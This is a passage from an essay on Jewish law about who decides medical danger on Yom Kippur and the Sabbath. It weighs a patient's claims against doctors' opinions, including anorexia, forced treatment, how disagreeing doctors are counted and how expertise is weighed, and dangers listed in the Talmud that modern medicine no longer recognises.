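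If Yannai's ruling rested only on confusion, a patient who is plainly lucid and gives reasons should get his authority back, a possibility Berger and Cahan raise. But the manuscripts of the Talmud suggest another basis. Klapper notes that several of them follow the word *tunba* with the rule that doubts about life are resolved leniently. In a fuller exchange in a Munich manuscript, the editors call the ruling obvious, reply that someone might have thought the patient knew better than the doctor, and answer that thought with the same rule. Copyists may have added these words to make the two halves of the passage match, so they are better evidence of how early readers understood Yannai than of what he meant. Still, the Jerusalem Talmud reaches the same result without mentioning confusion.

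The two reasons are compatible, and Shneur Zalman uses both. The doctor's warning creates a doubt, and the chance that the patient is confused explains why his denial doesn't dispel it. To dispel it, a lucid patient would therefore need to give reasons for thinking he isn't in danger. If he says he has fasted through the same illness twice without harm, he is offering medical evidence, and the doctor may change her mind. If he says he feels fine, he has shown only that he doesn't feel the danger, and a patient may not feel a dangerous illness. If he says he would rather die than eat on Yom Kippur, he hasn't denied the danger.

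Shneur Zalman and Kagan would feed a patient who insists on food that doctors say will harm him. Melamed instead sides with the doctor if she thinks that eating would endanger the patient's life, and he cites two later codes in support. Melamed's rule seems better.

### When denial is part of the illness

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which a person restricts food until she is dangerously underweight, often without recognising how serious her condition is. Jewish writers on eating disorders have turned to the Yom Kippur passage. A woman with anorexia may sincerely say that she feels well and wants to fast like everyone else, while her doctor says that a day without food and water could harm her. Under Yannai's ruling she eats even if she is sincere, because the ruling does not assume that the patient is lying.

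Her case also shows that lucidity is a weak test. Shneur Zalman imagined a patient too weak to notice how sick he was, and a family could probably see that. A woman with anorexia may be studying for a degree, know the laws of the fast better than her parents, and argue her case very well. Her judgment can be sound on almost everything except whether she needs food. If clear speech and good reasons were enough to restore a patient's authority, she would tend to regain it on the one subject where her illness makes her least reliable. Yom Kippur makes the problem worse because the whole community treats refusing food as a religious duty that day, and her family may mistake a symptom for piety.

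The asymmetry also helps her during recovery. If she says she needs to eat, perhaps because she knows that one day of fasting could lead her to restrict food again, she eats even if a doctor thinks her weight is now safe.

A patient who eats on a doctor's advice is limited to small, spaced portions, but measuring food and delaying the next mouthful may be exactly what someone with an eating disorder is trying to stop doing. Shneur Zalman lets doctors waive the limit even if they are unsure whether small portions are enough. He wrote this about physical need, but a doctor who thinks that measuring could bring on a relapse is also describing a danger to the patient's health.

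### Treating a patient against his will

In the sixteenth century, David ibn Zimra, known as Radbaz, gave a ruling about the Sabbath similar to Shneur Zalman's instruction to feed a patient who refuses. Radbaz, who lived in Egypt and the Land of Israel, was asked about a man who needed treatment that would break the Sabbath and refused it out of piety. The Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah's *Mandatory Medical Treatment* (2023) translates his answer. He ruled that people should force the treatment on the man. He called him a pious fool, the Talmud's name for someone who lets a woman drown because it would be immodest to look at her.

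Radbaz considered one defence of the man. Some authorities permitted a Jew to die rather than break a commandment, even when the law allowed him to break it, and Radbaz was inclined to agree. But the sick man's death would not honour God or strengthen other people's observance, as a martyr's death does, because everybody knows that the Sabbath gives way to serious illness.

Unlike the patient Yannai had in mind, this man is mistaken about the law. He may accept everything the doctors tell him about the danger, and Radbaz didn't suggest that he was confused. Abraham Gombiner's Magen Avraham, an influential seventeenth-century commentary on the Shulchan Aruch, soon blurred this distinction by citing Radbaz for a general rule of compelling a patient who refuses a treatment that one doctor calls necessary.

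Jacob Emden, an eighteenth-century German rabbi, narrowed this rule. He allowed compulsion only for a proven treatment, though he presumed that whatever an expert prescribes is proven. Nobody may force a patient who refuses because he doubts that the treatment works, even if he relies only on his own opinion, and especially not if he fears that it will harm him. But if the doctor is certain of the condition and has a tested remedy, Emden insisted on compulsion, even to amputate a limb. His reason, in Apple's translation in *Can you refuse medical treatment?*, is that the patient "is not free to destroy himself".

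The Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah finds a contradiction here, because Emden lets the doctor decide what is proven in one sentence and the patient in the next. A closer reading may resolve part of it. Emden calls for compulsion when the illness or wound is visible, and he may have meant that a patient can reasonably doubt a diagnosis of something nobody can see. His presumption in favour of experts would still be hard to explain.

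Modern writers draw opposite lessons from Emden. The Freehof Institute of Progressive Halakhah argues that he gave patients discretion because eighteenth-century medicine was uncertain, and that this discretion has shrunk as medicine has become more reliable. *Position Paper*, written by Cherlow, Ganzel and Bruchi for the Israeli rabbinic organisation Tzohar, notes that many medical decisions involve risks on both sides, so Emden's exception covers much of modern treatment. Both are right about some cases. Antibiotics for bacterial meningitis are as close to a proven remedy as medicine gets, but a surgeon who offers a one-in-three chance of survival has good evidence for that figure and still cannot say whether the operation will save a particular patient.

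Moshe Feinstein's rulings fit this division. As Cherlow and colleagues summarise them, people may compel a patient who refuses treatment out of despair, but not one who has weighed a risky operation and prefers a short but certain life to the chance of a longer one. If a patient distrusts his doctors, others must first try to find him one he trusts. According to *Patient Autonomy Right to Refuse Treatment in Jewish Law*, Feinstein permitted heavy pressure but not holding down a competent adult, and he ruled out any coercion likely to do more harm than good. This last limit applies to a patient with an eating disorder, for whom a forced meal at the family table might do lasting damage.

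The same survey describes a man of fifty who was blind from diabetes and had only one leg. His doctors agreed that he would die unless they amputated it, but he refused. Emden might well have ordered the operation. Shlomo Zalman Auerbach ruled that nobody should force the man or even try to persuade him, because the surgery was itself dangerous, would leave him without legs and would not cure his diabetes. But Auerbach required others to give such a patient food and oxygen, even against his will.

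Auerbach's exception for food matters on Yom Kippur because later authorities mostly accept refusals based on doubt that a treatment will work or fear of its effects. A sick person who refuses a meal because of the fast usually has neither reason. Cherlow and colleagues go furthest in deferring to the patient. They conclude that nobody should override a refusal based on reasonable worries about a treatment, even if doctors and rabbis both think the treatment necessary. But their examples are the risks of a procedure and the patient's condition afterwards, so even their rule gives little help to someone who simply wants to fast.

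### The young man who refused chemotherapy

Hayim David HaLevi, Sephardi chief rabbi of Tel Aviv, considered the case of a young man who refused the chemotherapy his doctors thought he needed and wanted homeopathy instead. HaLevi let him choose, based on "the heart knows its own bitterness", the same verse that lets a patient eat against medical advice.

The Talmudic text does not support this use of the verse. It quotes Proverbs only for a patient who says "I need". When the patient says "I don't need", Yannai rules for the doctor. As he states it, this ruling covers every patient who denies a need that his doctor affirms, and the rule about doubt would apply to a lucid patient too. Both points weigh against a possible defense of HaLevi, that self-knowledge is the general principle, that confusion is an exception to it, and that the young man was not confused.

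A more promising argument is that the young man was claiming a need for homeopathy. Gombiner lets a patient have a remedy that he says he needs, even if his doctor considers it unnecessary. That would allow the young man to take homeopathic pills along with the chemotherapy, but it gives him no reason to stop the chemotherapy. He also cannot feel a drug's effect on a tumour. He does know better than his doctors how much the treatment makes him suffer, and on this point the verse comes closest to his situation.

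HaLevi could have reached his conclusion with other arguments. Emden's exception protects a patient who fears that a treatment will harm him. Steinberg, in *Risky Treatments*, states that a patient may accept a dangerous treatment but is not obligated to. *Against Medical Advice* traces the duty to heal to the duty to return lost property, and argues that this duty binds the doctor but does not require the patient to follow her advice. The first two arguments depend on facts about the chemotherapy that the verse would make irrelevant. They are strong if the drugs are highly toxic and offer a few extra months, but weak if the young man has a cancer that chemotherapy usually cures.

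## What happens when doctors disagree?

A family that doubts one doctor's answer may ask another, who may disagree. Chapter 618 of the Shulchan Aruch covers such disagreements for Yom Kippur in three paragraphs, which Sefaria gives in translation with Isserles's glosses. The table below sets out their rules, along with an exception that Shneur Zalman and Kagan both accept for a pre-eminent expert (*muflag*), a doctor far more learned than those who disagree with him.

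| Says he must eat | Says he can fast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | One doctor (patient silent or unsure) | Eats |
| Two doctors | Two doctors, even if some are better experts | Eats |
| One doctor | Two doctors (patient silent or unsure) | Fasts |
| One doctor | One doctor and the patient | Fasts |
| One pre-eminent expert | Two lesser doctors, or one and the patient | Eats |
| Two doctors | A hundred doctors and the patient | Eats |
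| One doctor and the patient | A hundred doctors | Eats |

Isserles added the case in the last row, even though a patient who says he needs food already eats on his own word, because someone might suspect that the patient is only repeating what his doctor told him. He ruled that nobody should worry about that.

### Three cases

Suppose a woman of seventy comes home from hospital the day before Yom Kippur, after a week with pneumonia. Her family doctor tells her to eat and drink, because dehydration could set her back. The consultant who discharged her thinks she can fast, and she says she doesn't know whether she can. Because the doctors are evenly divided, she eats.

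If she says instead that she feels strong enough, she fasts. In *Laws Relating to a Sick Person on Yom Kippur*, Shneur Zalman stops attributing a patient's denial to confusion once a doctor agrees with it. This is a weak reason, because the consultant's opinion of her lungs is no evidence that her mind is clear, and she may be repeating what he said. Isserles could dismiss that worry because in his case the patient ate, so a mistake would only mean a missed fast, whereas here it could kill her. The rule is riskier still for a woman with anorexia, who could outvote the doctor treating her by finding one other doctor who thinks she looks well enough to fast. Her family could answer that the treating doctor is a pre-eminent expert, or that the other one doesn't know eating disorders.

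Suppose another hospital doctor agrees with the consultant, and the woman with pneumonia has no opinion. The family doctor is outnumbered two to one, so she fasts. But if he asks a partner in his practice to examine her, and the partner also tells her to eat, she eats, no matter how many hospital doctors disagree.

In the last case, a lung specialist tells her to eat, while a general physician and an orthopaedic surgeon say she can fast. The surgeon admits that he knows little about pneumonia, so his opinion doesn't count. That leaves one doctor on each side, and she eats. Karo's earlier commentary (in Hebrew in Sefaria's *Beit Yosef, Orach Chayim 618.8*) quotes the fourteenth-century authority Yerucham ben Meshullam, who says that the opinions of doctors who claim to know an illness count even if everyone knows they are weaker doctors. If the surgeon had claimed to know pneumonia, the family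 would have had to ask whether the specialist was pre-eminent.

### Why two doctors equal a hundred

The number two comes from the law of evidence. Deuteronomy 19:15 requires two witnesses to establish a fact, and Rav Safra, a fourth-century Babylonian rabbi, said that two witnesses carry the same weight as a hundred. If two people testify that a debtor repaid a loan and a hundred testify that he didn't, the court does not decide by counting them.

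Doctors don't fit this rule easily, because they estimate what will happen rather than report what they saw, as witnesses do. The Talmud's editors made the same distinction in the passage about the sick person, which Sefaria translates. They noted that Rav Safra's saying applies to testimony, while estimates follow the majority. If three appraisers value a damaged field at a hundred coins and two value it at eighty, the court accepts the higher figure. The court also can't err on the side of caution in a dispute about money, because whatever it spares the defendant it takes from the claimant.

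By this reasoning, three doctors who say "fast" should overrule two who say "eat". The editors answered that the majority governs only estimates about money, and that doubts about life are resolved leniently. The patient eats because of this leniency, and the law of witnesses only helps to explain why two doctors are enough. Shneur Zalman draws the parallel that two competent doctors who agree have the standing of pre-eminent experts, much as two witnesses have the standing of a hundred.

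Nahmanides gave another explanation in his treatise, which is available on Sefaria. Once two doctors have warned of danger, the household needs no further estimates and treats any others as if they didn't exist. He had to account for murder trials, in which courts estimated by majority whether a blow was strong enough to kill, even though the defendant's life was at stake. He replied that a court must hear all its judges, while a household may stop asking doctors. He added that a court could not convict by a majority of one, so a simple majority was not always enough even in court. His explanation works best if the two warnings come first. If a hundred doctors have already examined the patient and found no danger, it is less clear why two later opinions should cancel theirs.

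Some major authorities, including Maimonides and Rashi, did not accept the rule and let the majority decide even where life is at stake, so three doctors who say "fast" outweigh two who say "eat". Ezekiel Landau, an eighteenth-century rabbi in Prague, argued that when two observers contradict a hundred, the two are probably mistaken, and that two witnesses count as much as a hundred only because the Torah decreed it. Joel Sirkis, an early seventeenth-century Polish rabbi known as the Bach after his commentary, listed several authorities who agreed with Maimonides. He still sided with the two doctors who say "eat" if all the doctors were equally expert, according to Sefaria's *Bach, Orach Chayim 618.10*.

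### Why one warning can lose

If doubts about danger to life are resolved leniently, it is surprising that two doctors can overrule one competent doctor who tells a patient to eat. The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham, in *The Reliability of Two Doctors*, suggests that a lone opinion may be a mistake, while it is hard to assume that two experts are both mistaken.

Some invented figures show how far this goes. Suppose that one in ten patients like the woman with pneumonia would be in danger if she fasted. A doctor recognises the danger in eight cases out of ten, and gives a false alarm for one safe patient in ten. If doctors make their mistakes independently, the chance that she is in danger comes out as follows:

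| Doctors' opinions | Chance of danger | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| One "eat", one "fast" | About 16% | Eats |
| One "eat", two "fast" | About 4% | Fasts |
| Two "eat", one "fast" | About 61% | Eats |
| Two "eat", five "fast" | About 0.4% | Eats |

The first three results support Abraham. When two doctors reject a warning, the danger is less likely than it was before anyone examined her, and when a colleague confirms the warning, the danger becomes more likely than not. But the last row counts against him, because she eats at a much lower risk than the one at which she had to fast. Real doctors share training and blind spots, so agreement among five of them is weaker evidence than the calculation assumes. That narrows the gap between the two risks, but it can hardly justify ignoring a hundred doctors.

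Even the 4% risk is a real danger, and many people would drink a glass of water to avoid it. So under the law, a warning of danger is not always enough, even from a qualified doctor. This seems inconsistent with the case of the collapsed building, where people dig without knowing whether anyone is underneath. The difference may be that nobody has yet seen under the rubble, whereas two doctors have examined the patient and found no danger.

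Later rabbis disagreed about why those two opinions should count as settled. Moses Sofer, the leading Hungarian rabbi of the early nineteenth century, considered all medical opinions doubtful because they are estimates, but thought that two could still override one. Yosef Shalom Elyashiv, a Jerusalem authority on Jewish law who died in 2012, objected that doubtful opinions should not override another that is just as doubtful. He concluded that the Talmud's doctors were reporting something they could see, presumably how weak the patient was. On his view, two doctors today would not overrule a third when they disagree about probabilities, such as the chance that fasting will damage a kidney. Since much modern advice about fasting rests on probabilities, Elyashiv's explanation could give the lone doctor far more weight than Sofer's does.

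A patient who believes the lone doctor can also change the result, so in practice the other doctors overrule his warning only if the patient isn't convinced by it. Abraham thinks the decision depends in practice on the patient, who may follow the minority if he fears it is right, but doesn't have to. Karo's code doesn't say this, but its rules lead to nearly the same result. If the family doctor persuades the woman and she says she needs to eat, she eats, and under Isserles's gloss nobody asks whether she is only repeating his view.

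### Number or expertise?

The Mishnah says that a sick person eats on the advice of "experts", and medieval authorities disagreed about how to weigh a doctor's expertise against the number of doctors on the other side. Nissim of Gerona, a fourteenth-century Catalan authority, argued from the word "experts" that a true expert overrides two ordinary doctors, whether he says "eat" or "fast". If it is unclear whether his expertise outweighs their numbers, the patient eats. Maimonides wrote that one follows "the majority or the experts". Vidal of Tolosa, who wrote the standard commentary on Maimonides's code, took this to mean that the majority prevails and expertise breaks a tie. Nahmanides agreed about ties, but held that a pre-eminent expert overrides a majority when he says that the patient must eat.

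| | One doctor says "eat", a greater expert says "fast" | Two doctors say "eat", a greater expert says "fast" | A greater expert says "eat", two doctors say "fast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nissim of Gerona | Fasts, if the expert is clearly superior | Fasts, if the expert is clearly superior | Eats |
| Maimonides, as Vidal explains him | Fasts | Eats | Fasts |
| Nahmanides | Fasts | Eats | Eats, if the expert is pre-eminent |
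| Isserles | Eats | Eats | Not covered in his gloss; Kagan and Shneur Zalman follow Nahmanides |

Nahmanides and Nissim both drew on the rivalry between the schools of Shammai and Hillel in the first century. The Talmud says that Shammai's school, though outnumbered, followed its own rulings because it was sharper. Nahmanides concluded that exceptional learning can outweigh numbers, but only in favor of caution, which for a sick person means giving him food. According to Yeshiva.co, a website for Torah study, the twelfth-century authority Abraham ben David instead used the rivalry to show that a court follows two minor judges over one great one, since Jewish law eventually followed Hillel's majority. Hai Gaon, who headed a Babylonian academy around the year 1000, preferred the greater judge if he gave good reasons. Chapter 618 doesn't require doctors to give their reasons, and it might be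 better if it did.

Isserles disagreed with most of his predecessors about ties. He ruled in his gloss that when two doctors say a patient must eat and two say he can fast, the patient eats, even if the better experts say he can fast. Sirkis thought Asher ben Yehiel had taken the same approach, but he rejected the gloss because he was unwilling to be more lenient than most of the earlier authorities. Gombiner cited Sirkis in the Magen Avraham for the rule that a pre-eminent expert breaks a tie, even when he says the patient can fast.

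Sirkis went further and thought it obvious that the patient fasts if two doctors say "eat" while a hundred better doctors say "fast". Shneur Zalman ruled the opposite, and Kagan understood Isserles to agree with Shneur Zalman. The best-known rule in the chapter is therefore disputed in this case.

Ephraim Zalman Margolioth, a Galician rabbi of the early nineteenth century, sought a middle position in Mateh Ephraim, his guide to the autumn holidays. He applied Isserles's leniency only when the doctor who says "eat" is also an expert, even if a lesser one. If an ordinary practitioner says "eat" and a pre-eminent expert disagrees, the household follows the expert. The *Who Determines Danger?* chapter also cites Margolioth in ruling that doctors who are both more numerous and clearly more expert can require a patient to fast, even if two others tell him to eat.

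Margolioth's limit is the most sensible of these rulings, because whether an expert's denial leaves any doubt depends on how much better he is than the other doctor. No doubt remains when a senior doctor points out that a junior one has misread a blood test, but some does when two experienced doctors read the same test differently. However, Margolioth left the final assessment to a rabbi, who may be no better than the family at telling a great doctor from a merely confident one.

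### Does the lone warning also lose on the Sabbath?

Chapter 328:10, Karo's corresponding paragraph on the Sabbath, covers only a tie. If one doctor says that treatment requires breaking the Sabbath and another says that it doesn't, the household breaks it. Gombiner's note there includes a rule about compelling a patient on one doctor's word, but it doesn't settle what to do when two doctors oppose one, because only the patient opposes the doctor in that case. Karo's earlier commentary, however, applies the rules for doctors on Yom Kippur to the Sabbath too, so on either day, two doctors who say that the patient doesn't need to break the Sabbath or the fast should overrule one who says that the patient does.

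Nahmanides offers some support for this. Sefaria's *Maggid Mishneh on Mishneh Torah, Sabbath 2.5*, Vidal's commentary, quotes him on internal wounds, for which a household breaks the Sabbath without asking anyone. He wrote that they may not do so if the doctor or the patient says it is unnecessary. If one informed person's denial can override the law's presumption of danger, then two doctors who deny the danger can presumably overrule one who affirms it.

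Breaking the Sabbath is also a graver offence than eating on Yom Kippur, which supports the same conclusion. But the danger may also be greater in a Sabbath case, because someone who fasts against advice usually has hours to change his mind, while a man with a blocked artery may not.

Suppose the father with the tight chest says he doesn't know whether he needs a hospital. Of three guests who are doctors, one wants him to go and two think he has heartburn. The rule keeps him at home only if those two say that he is not in danger. Without a cardiogram, a careful doctor would probably say only that heartburn is more likely. That is close to "I don't know", which cannot cancel a warning, so the father goes unless both of them can rule out a heart attack.

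If the only doctor present says to go, the family goes and does not have to collect other opinions. A note on Sefaria to Maimonides's chapter infers from his wording that people may rely on the local doctor and need not look for a greater expert further away. Eliezer Waldenberg, a twentieth-century Jerusalem authority on Jewish law who wrote widely on medicine, held that nobody can force a dissenting doctor to give a treatment that breaks the Sabbath if he is sure that one which keeps it will be enough. Somebody else then has to act on the other doctor's advice.

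### Specialists and guidelines

Medicine now has formal specialties, and a practical guide to the fast on BHOL, an Israeli Orthodox website, roughly equates a specialist with the pre-eminent expert. Under the guide, a lone doctor who says "eat" prevails over two who disagree if he is a bigger specialist than they are. Nahmanides set a higher bar. He required someone exceptional among doctors, and a newly qualified cardiologist is a specialist but is not exceptional even among cardiologists. When the specialist is the one who says "fast", the guide keeps the older rule, and two other doctors overrule him.

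According to Yitzchak Zilberstein, a posek who writes on medical questions, his father-in-law Elyashiv held that the greater expert prevails if the doctors disagree about the diagnosis. If they agree on the diagnosis and differ only about the risk of fasting, the expert has no special insight. Zilberstein gives an example of each case. If a patient has chest pain and one doctor suspects the heart but the expert diagnoses acid reflux, the patient fasts. If a patient is recovering from hepatitis and the expert thinks fasting is safe but another doctor doesn't, the patient eats.

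The distinction is useful, but the examples suggest that it is too sharp. A liver specialist who has watched hundreds of patients recover from hepatitis surely knows more about how a day without water affects them. And the expert's diagnosis of reflux is only as reliable as his grounds for ruling out a heart problem. It deserves to prevail if he has seen normal test results, but if he has only heard the patient's description, it is a guess, even if his guesses are usually right.

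Some disputes have no cautious side, as when one surgeon wants to operate and another advises drugs. Leniency about doubtful danger doesn't help here, because the patient could die either way. Zilberstein says the family should follow the pre-eminent expert if there is one, and otherwise ask a third doctor and go with the majority. If they can't find a third, they should follow the more senior of the two, or choose the more passive course if the two are equals. This order resembles Maimonides's in putting numbers before seniority, and it gives no special weight to the doctor who warns of danger.

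It is harder to decide how much weight a published guideline should have against a doctor's opinion. Suppose a professional society advises that patients with a certain illness can fast safely, and one clinician tells her patient to eat. Even if twenty specialists wrote the guideline, this may not count as twenty against one, because none of them has met the patient and the clinician may have noticed something unusual about him. If she has, she isn't contradicting the specialists, since they wrote about typical patients. If she simply dislikes the guideline, she looks much more like the lone doctor who is overruled by the majority. The chapter *Who Determines Danger?* reasons similarly about alternative medicine. If conventional doctors say "fast" and alternative practitioners say "eat", the patient fasts, because the conventional doctors are more numerous and have research to support their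 view. A patient who is convinced that the alternative practitioner is right may still eat.

General advice can also err towards eating. According to *Yom Kippur*, a set of rulings for patients, healthy women fast at every stage of pregnancy, even if they have to spend the day in bed. A note there reports that Auerbach rejected the view of doctors who advise all pregnant women to eat or drink in small measured amounts. A simple count would have gone against him, since many more than two doctors were saying "eat". He may have thought that these doctors had not assessed any individual woman and were stating a policy for a whole class, most of whom were in no danger. If a doctor examines a particular woman and fears for her, that doctor's warning counts.

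A guideline also makes it harder to count opinions. Two doctors who tell a patient to eat because they follow the same guideline are in effect giving one opinion, so the argument that two experts rarely make the same mistake no longer applies.

### Defensive advice

A doctor may tell a patient to eat on Yom Kippur because he is afraid of being blamed. The family may sue if the patient fasts and collapses, but not if the patient eats or drinks unnecessarily. *Who Determines Danger?* doesn't mention lawsuits, but it complains that many doctors tell every sick person to eat, out of excessive caution or too little respect for the fast. Strictly speaking, a patient whose doctor forbids him to fast must obey, but Sheilot's *Rabbi's advice for an ill person on Yom Kippur* recommends consulting a rabbi as well, in case the advice reflects the doctor's attitude to the day and not a medical need.

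Melamed suggests that a doctor who is unsure whether a patient can safely fast on Yom Kippur imagine learning that day that the patient is fasting, and ask himself whether he would break the holy day by driving ten minutes to tell the patient to eat. If he would, he believes the danger is real, and if he wouldn't, he should tell the patient to fast. Unlike the threat of a lawsuit, this test gives the doctor a reason not to be too cautious. It works only for a doctor who minds driving on Yom Kippur, and Melamed says it suits the average doctor, who is neither lazy nor eager to rush between patients.

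Patients also contribute to the problem, because doctors depend on what patients tell them. Melamed notes that someone who presses for permission to eat may sound sicker than he is, and the doctor then answers cautiously. Melamed puts most of the blame for the mistake on the patient.

The rules for counting doctors give little protection against advice meant to protect the doctor from blame. Two doctors can overrule one who makes a mistake, but colleagues share the same fear of blame. Two doctors at the same hospital may both say that a patient should eat because the hospital's lawyers prefer that answer, and under Karo's rule their agreement outweighs a hundred doctors who disagree. The family can't safely ignore a doctor whose motives they suspect, because the doctor may still be right.

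Ideally before the fast, the family should ask the doctor what he thinks might happen to this patient, and why, because "I can't promise that nothing will happen" is true of every patient, including healthy ones. If he names a complication, that is a medical warning, whatever his motive. If he has examined the patient and really can't tell, the patient eats because of the doubt. If Yom Kippur has already begun and the family never asked anyone else, Melamed rules that the patient should eat, even if the doctor who told him to has no regard for the fast.

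## Who counts as an expert, and when is none needed?

A family doesn't need to ask doctors or count their opinions if Jewish law already lists the patient's condition as dangerous. For any other condition, someone has to judge the danger, and that person doesn't always have to be a doctor.

### Dangers that need no assessment

Maimonides's code already contained much of the list in chapter 328 of the Shulchan Aruch. OU Torah's *Internal Injuries* summarizes his definition of an internal wound as any affliction from the lips inward, whether in the mouth, digestive tract, liver or spleen. He gave the same status to a wound on the back of the hand or foot, and to a fever that makes the skin bristle. Chapter 328 also covers the bites of mad dogs and deadly crawling animals, a swallowed leech, an abscess, a wound made by iron, and several eye conditions.

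Peninei Halakha puts the list into modern terms. Internal injuries include severe pain and internal bleeding, and the entry for the hand and foot refers to infections and dangerous cuts. Melamed says that today's doctors agree with the list in principle but use other names. That is true of snake bites and very high fevers, but less so of sore eyes.

Someone in the household must still recognise that the patient has a listed condition. Solomon ibn Adret defined an internal wound as damage to an internal organ from an injury or an abscess. In a passage that Vidal of Tolosa quotes, available in Hebrew on Sefaria, he added that aches are not wounds, and that nobody may break the Sabbath for an ache unless a wound is causing it. A heart attack damages an internal organ, so it seems to fit his definition, but the family at dinner knows only that the father's chest feels tight. Severe pain is enough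 on Melamed's reading, but on Ibn Adret's the family must still ask what is causing it.

Nahmanides held that the presumption of danger can be rebutted by a doctor's or patient's denial, or by people's experience that an illness of this kind can safely wait. Karo's paragraph on internal wounds repeats the point about experience but leaves out the denial.

Joseph Teomim, who wrote the Pri Megadim in the eighteenth century, ruled that if the Talmud calls a condition dangerous, people should not listen to a doctor or patient who says the Sabbath can be kept. He was discussing wounds made by iron, and relied on Joel Sirkis, who had ruled the same way about scurvy.

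The two rulings would be compatible if Nahmanides meant a doctor who says that a particular patient's wound can wait, and Teomim meant a doctor who says that such wounds are never dangerous. For example, a surgeon who cleans a shallow cut on the back of a hand and tells the patient to come back on Sunday isn't contradicting the Talmud. However, Teomim didn't limit his ruling to doctors who make the general claim, and he seems to have thought that the doctor's denial was false.

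### When medicine no longer sees the danger

The eye is the hardest entry to defend medically. Shmuel permitted treating an inflamed eye on the Sabbath, and the Talmud explains that the vessels of the eye reach the heart. Maimonides and Karo therefore listed discharge, bleeding, and tears caused by pain as dangerous. Doctors today don't think a sore eye threatens the heart. At most they see a danger to sight, and Karo ruled that danger to a single limb or organ does not justify work that the Torah itself forbids. The Hebrew chapter *פיקוח נפש בזמן חז"ל שאינו שייך בזמן הזה* (2024), whose title refers to dangers of the Talmud's time that no longer apply, collects the rabbis' answers to this problem.

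Some authorities would keep the Talmud's list unchanged. Their main precedent comes from the dietary laws, under which an animal is not kosher if it has any of a fixed list of fatal defects. Maimonides ruled that this list stands even if medicine shows that some of the defects are not fatal. His reason, quoted in a note in Sefaria's *Mishneh Torah, Sabbath.11.5*, is the command in Deuteronomy 17:11 to follow the sages' instructions. When a man testified that an animal with a listed defect had survived for a year, Ibn Adret went further and replied that it was better to reject that witness and a thousand like him than one point on which the sages had agreed.

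This precedent is weaker than it looks, because whether a patient is in danger depends on what will actually happen to him. Kosher status is a legal matter that a fixed list can settle, regardless of what would have happened to the animal. Moses Sofer wrote that nature conforms to the rulings of the sages in matters that concern the Torah but follows its usual course elsewhere. The danger from a sore eye could belong to either group, since whether the Sabbath may be broken depends on it, but it also seems to be a medical fact that people must establish before they apply the law. Treating it as a medical fact fits Shmuel's proof from "live by them" better, because that verse is about whether people survive.

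Maimonides's son Abraham denied that the sages' authority extended to medicine. He thought their greatness in explaining the Torah did not oblige anyone to defend everything they had said about medicine, nature and astronomy.

Other rabbis avoided saying that the Talmud was wrong by arguing that nature had changed. The Talmud required people to wash a baby in hot water before and after circumcision, and to heat more water on the Sabbath if the first batch spilled, because the baby would otherwise be in danger. Karo wrote that leaving the baby unwashed had been dangerous in the Talmud's time but that people no longer washed babies this way, and Kagan explained that nature had changed.

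Zilberstein asked Elyashiv whether the same was true of the eye. Elyashiv answered that doctors understand what the Talmud says about washing a baby, so people can rely on them when they say it no longer applies. But doctors don't understand the Talmud's connection between the eye and the heart, which he took to mean that they lack some knowledge the sages had. This is a strange test, because doctors are bound to fail it whenever the Talmud's anatomy is mistaken. Elyashiv seems to have had doubts too, since Zilberstein reports that he considered it possible that nature had changed here, in which case nobody should do work forbidden by the Torah for an eye condition that doctors are sure is not life-threatening. Elyashiv left the question open.

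Abraham Isaac Kook, the first Ashkenazi chief rabbi of Mandatory Palestine, argued that a doctor's statement never establishes more than a doubt, since even doctors cannot regard their conclusions as certain. *פיקוח נפש בזמן חז"ל שאינו שייך בזמן הזה* draws two conclusions from this. If doctors deny a danger that the sages saw, people break the Sabbath, because the doctors have not removed the doubt. If doctors warn of a danger where the sages saw none, such as an infection, people also break the Sabbath, because the doctors have created a doubt. This protects patients better than following the Talmud alone, but families would break the Sabbath for every sore eye.

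The chapter itself suggests that the Talmud permitted treatment only when the eye condition was known to be dangerous. A rabbinic commentary on Deuteronomy similarly allows people to treat earache on the Sabbath "if it is a danger". The medieval commentator Menachem Meiri knew of authorities who read the passage about the eye this way, though he disagreed and would have broken the Sabbath to save a single organ. Their reading is the most attractive of these answers. Under it, a family could take a child with a swollen eye to hospital if someone feared an infection was spreading, and wait until nightfall if a doctor said it was ordinary conjunctivitis.

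Rabbis have been quicker to accept new dangers than to drop old ones. Karo did not class the loss of a limb as a danger to life, but Peninei Halakha's *Illness That Is Not Life-Threatening* notes that in practice people almost always treat it as one, because infection can set in.

The law on babies born in the eighth month has changed greatly. Isaac ben Sheshet, a fourteenth-century authority, refused to let doctors' views about whether such babies could live affect a ruling about a widow's freedom to remarry. He wrote that people who judged the Torah by medical science would end up denying that it came from heaven. For centuries the law also forbade breaking the Sabbath for an eighth-month baby without grown hair and nails, because people believed it was certain to die. Melamed's Yeshivat Har Bracha rules in a newspaper column that, since the invention of the incubator, people break the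 Sabbath for any premature baby whom doctors give a chance of long-term survival.

### Ordinary people, nurses and medics

If a condition isn't on the list, Karo's chapter calls for an assessment. But paragraph 10 cites an opinion that no expert is necessary, since everyone is something of an expert and doubt about danger to life is grounds for leniency. In *Illnesses which require a Doctors evaluation*, Shneur Zalman adds that the layperson must say he recognises the illness. The layperson doesn't have to be sure that it is dangerous, but his word counts only if no doctor denies the danger. Even if he is certain, he cannot override a doctor who says the Sabbath can be kept.

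If a guest whose brother died of a heart attack says the father looks just as his brother did, the family should act on it. If the doctor at the table then rules out danger, the guest's opinion no longer counts, although the father's own would.

The layperson must also be Jewish. All Daf's *A Dangerously-Ill Person* gives Kagan's reason, that a Jew understands what breaking the Sabbath involves. A person who takes the Sabbath seriously won't tell a family to break it on a whim, so his warning shows real concern, though not medical knowledge. The codes use the same argument to believe a patient who asks for food on Yom Kippur, and it has the same weakness there, since a sincere person can be wrong. The requirement also excludes some good witnesses. A non-Jewish neighbour who nursed her husband through heart disease may recognise the father's symptoms better than anyone at the table. Her warning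 might still lead the family to act if it makes one of them think that he could be in danger.

Karo's chapter has no separate rule for nurses or ambulance medics. Melamed lets people consult them as well as doctors, but he doesn't say what happens if a nurse disagrees with a doctor. If she counts as a layperson, the doctor prevails, but if she counts as an expert, opinion is evenly divided and the family breaks the Sabbath. Since the codes count even doctors only if they know the illness, her status should depend on her knowledge, not her title. An intensive-care nurse who has seen hundreds of cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, should count as an expert on it, while a nurse who has worked only in a dental surgery probably shouldn't.

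An ambulance crew can usually act on the possibility that a patient's life is in danger and let the hospital rule it out. Finchas, in *Medical Halacha*, describes every call to Hatzalah, a Jewish volunteer ambulance service, as potentially life-threatening.

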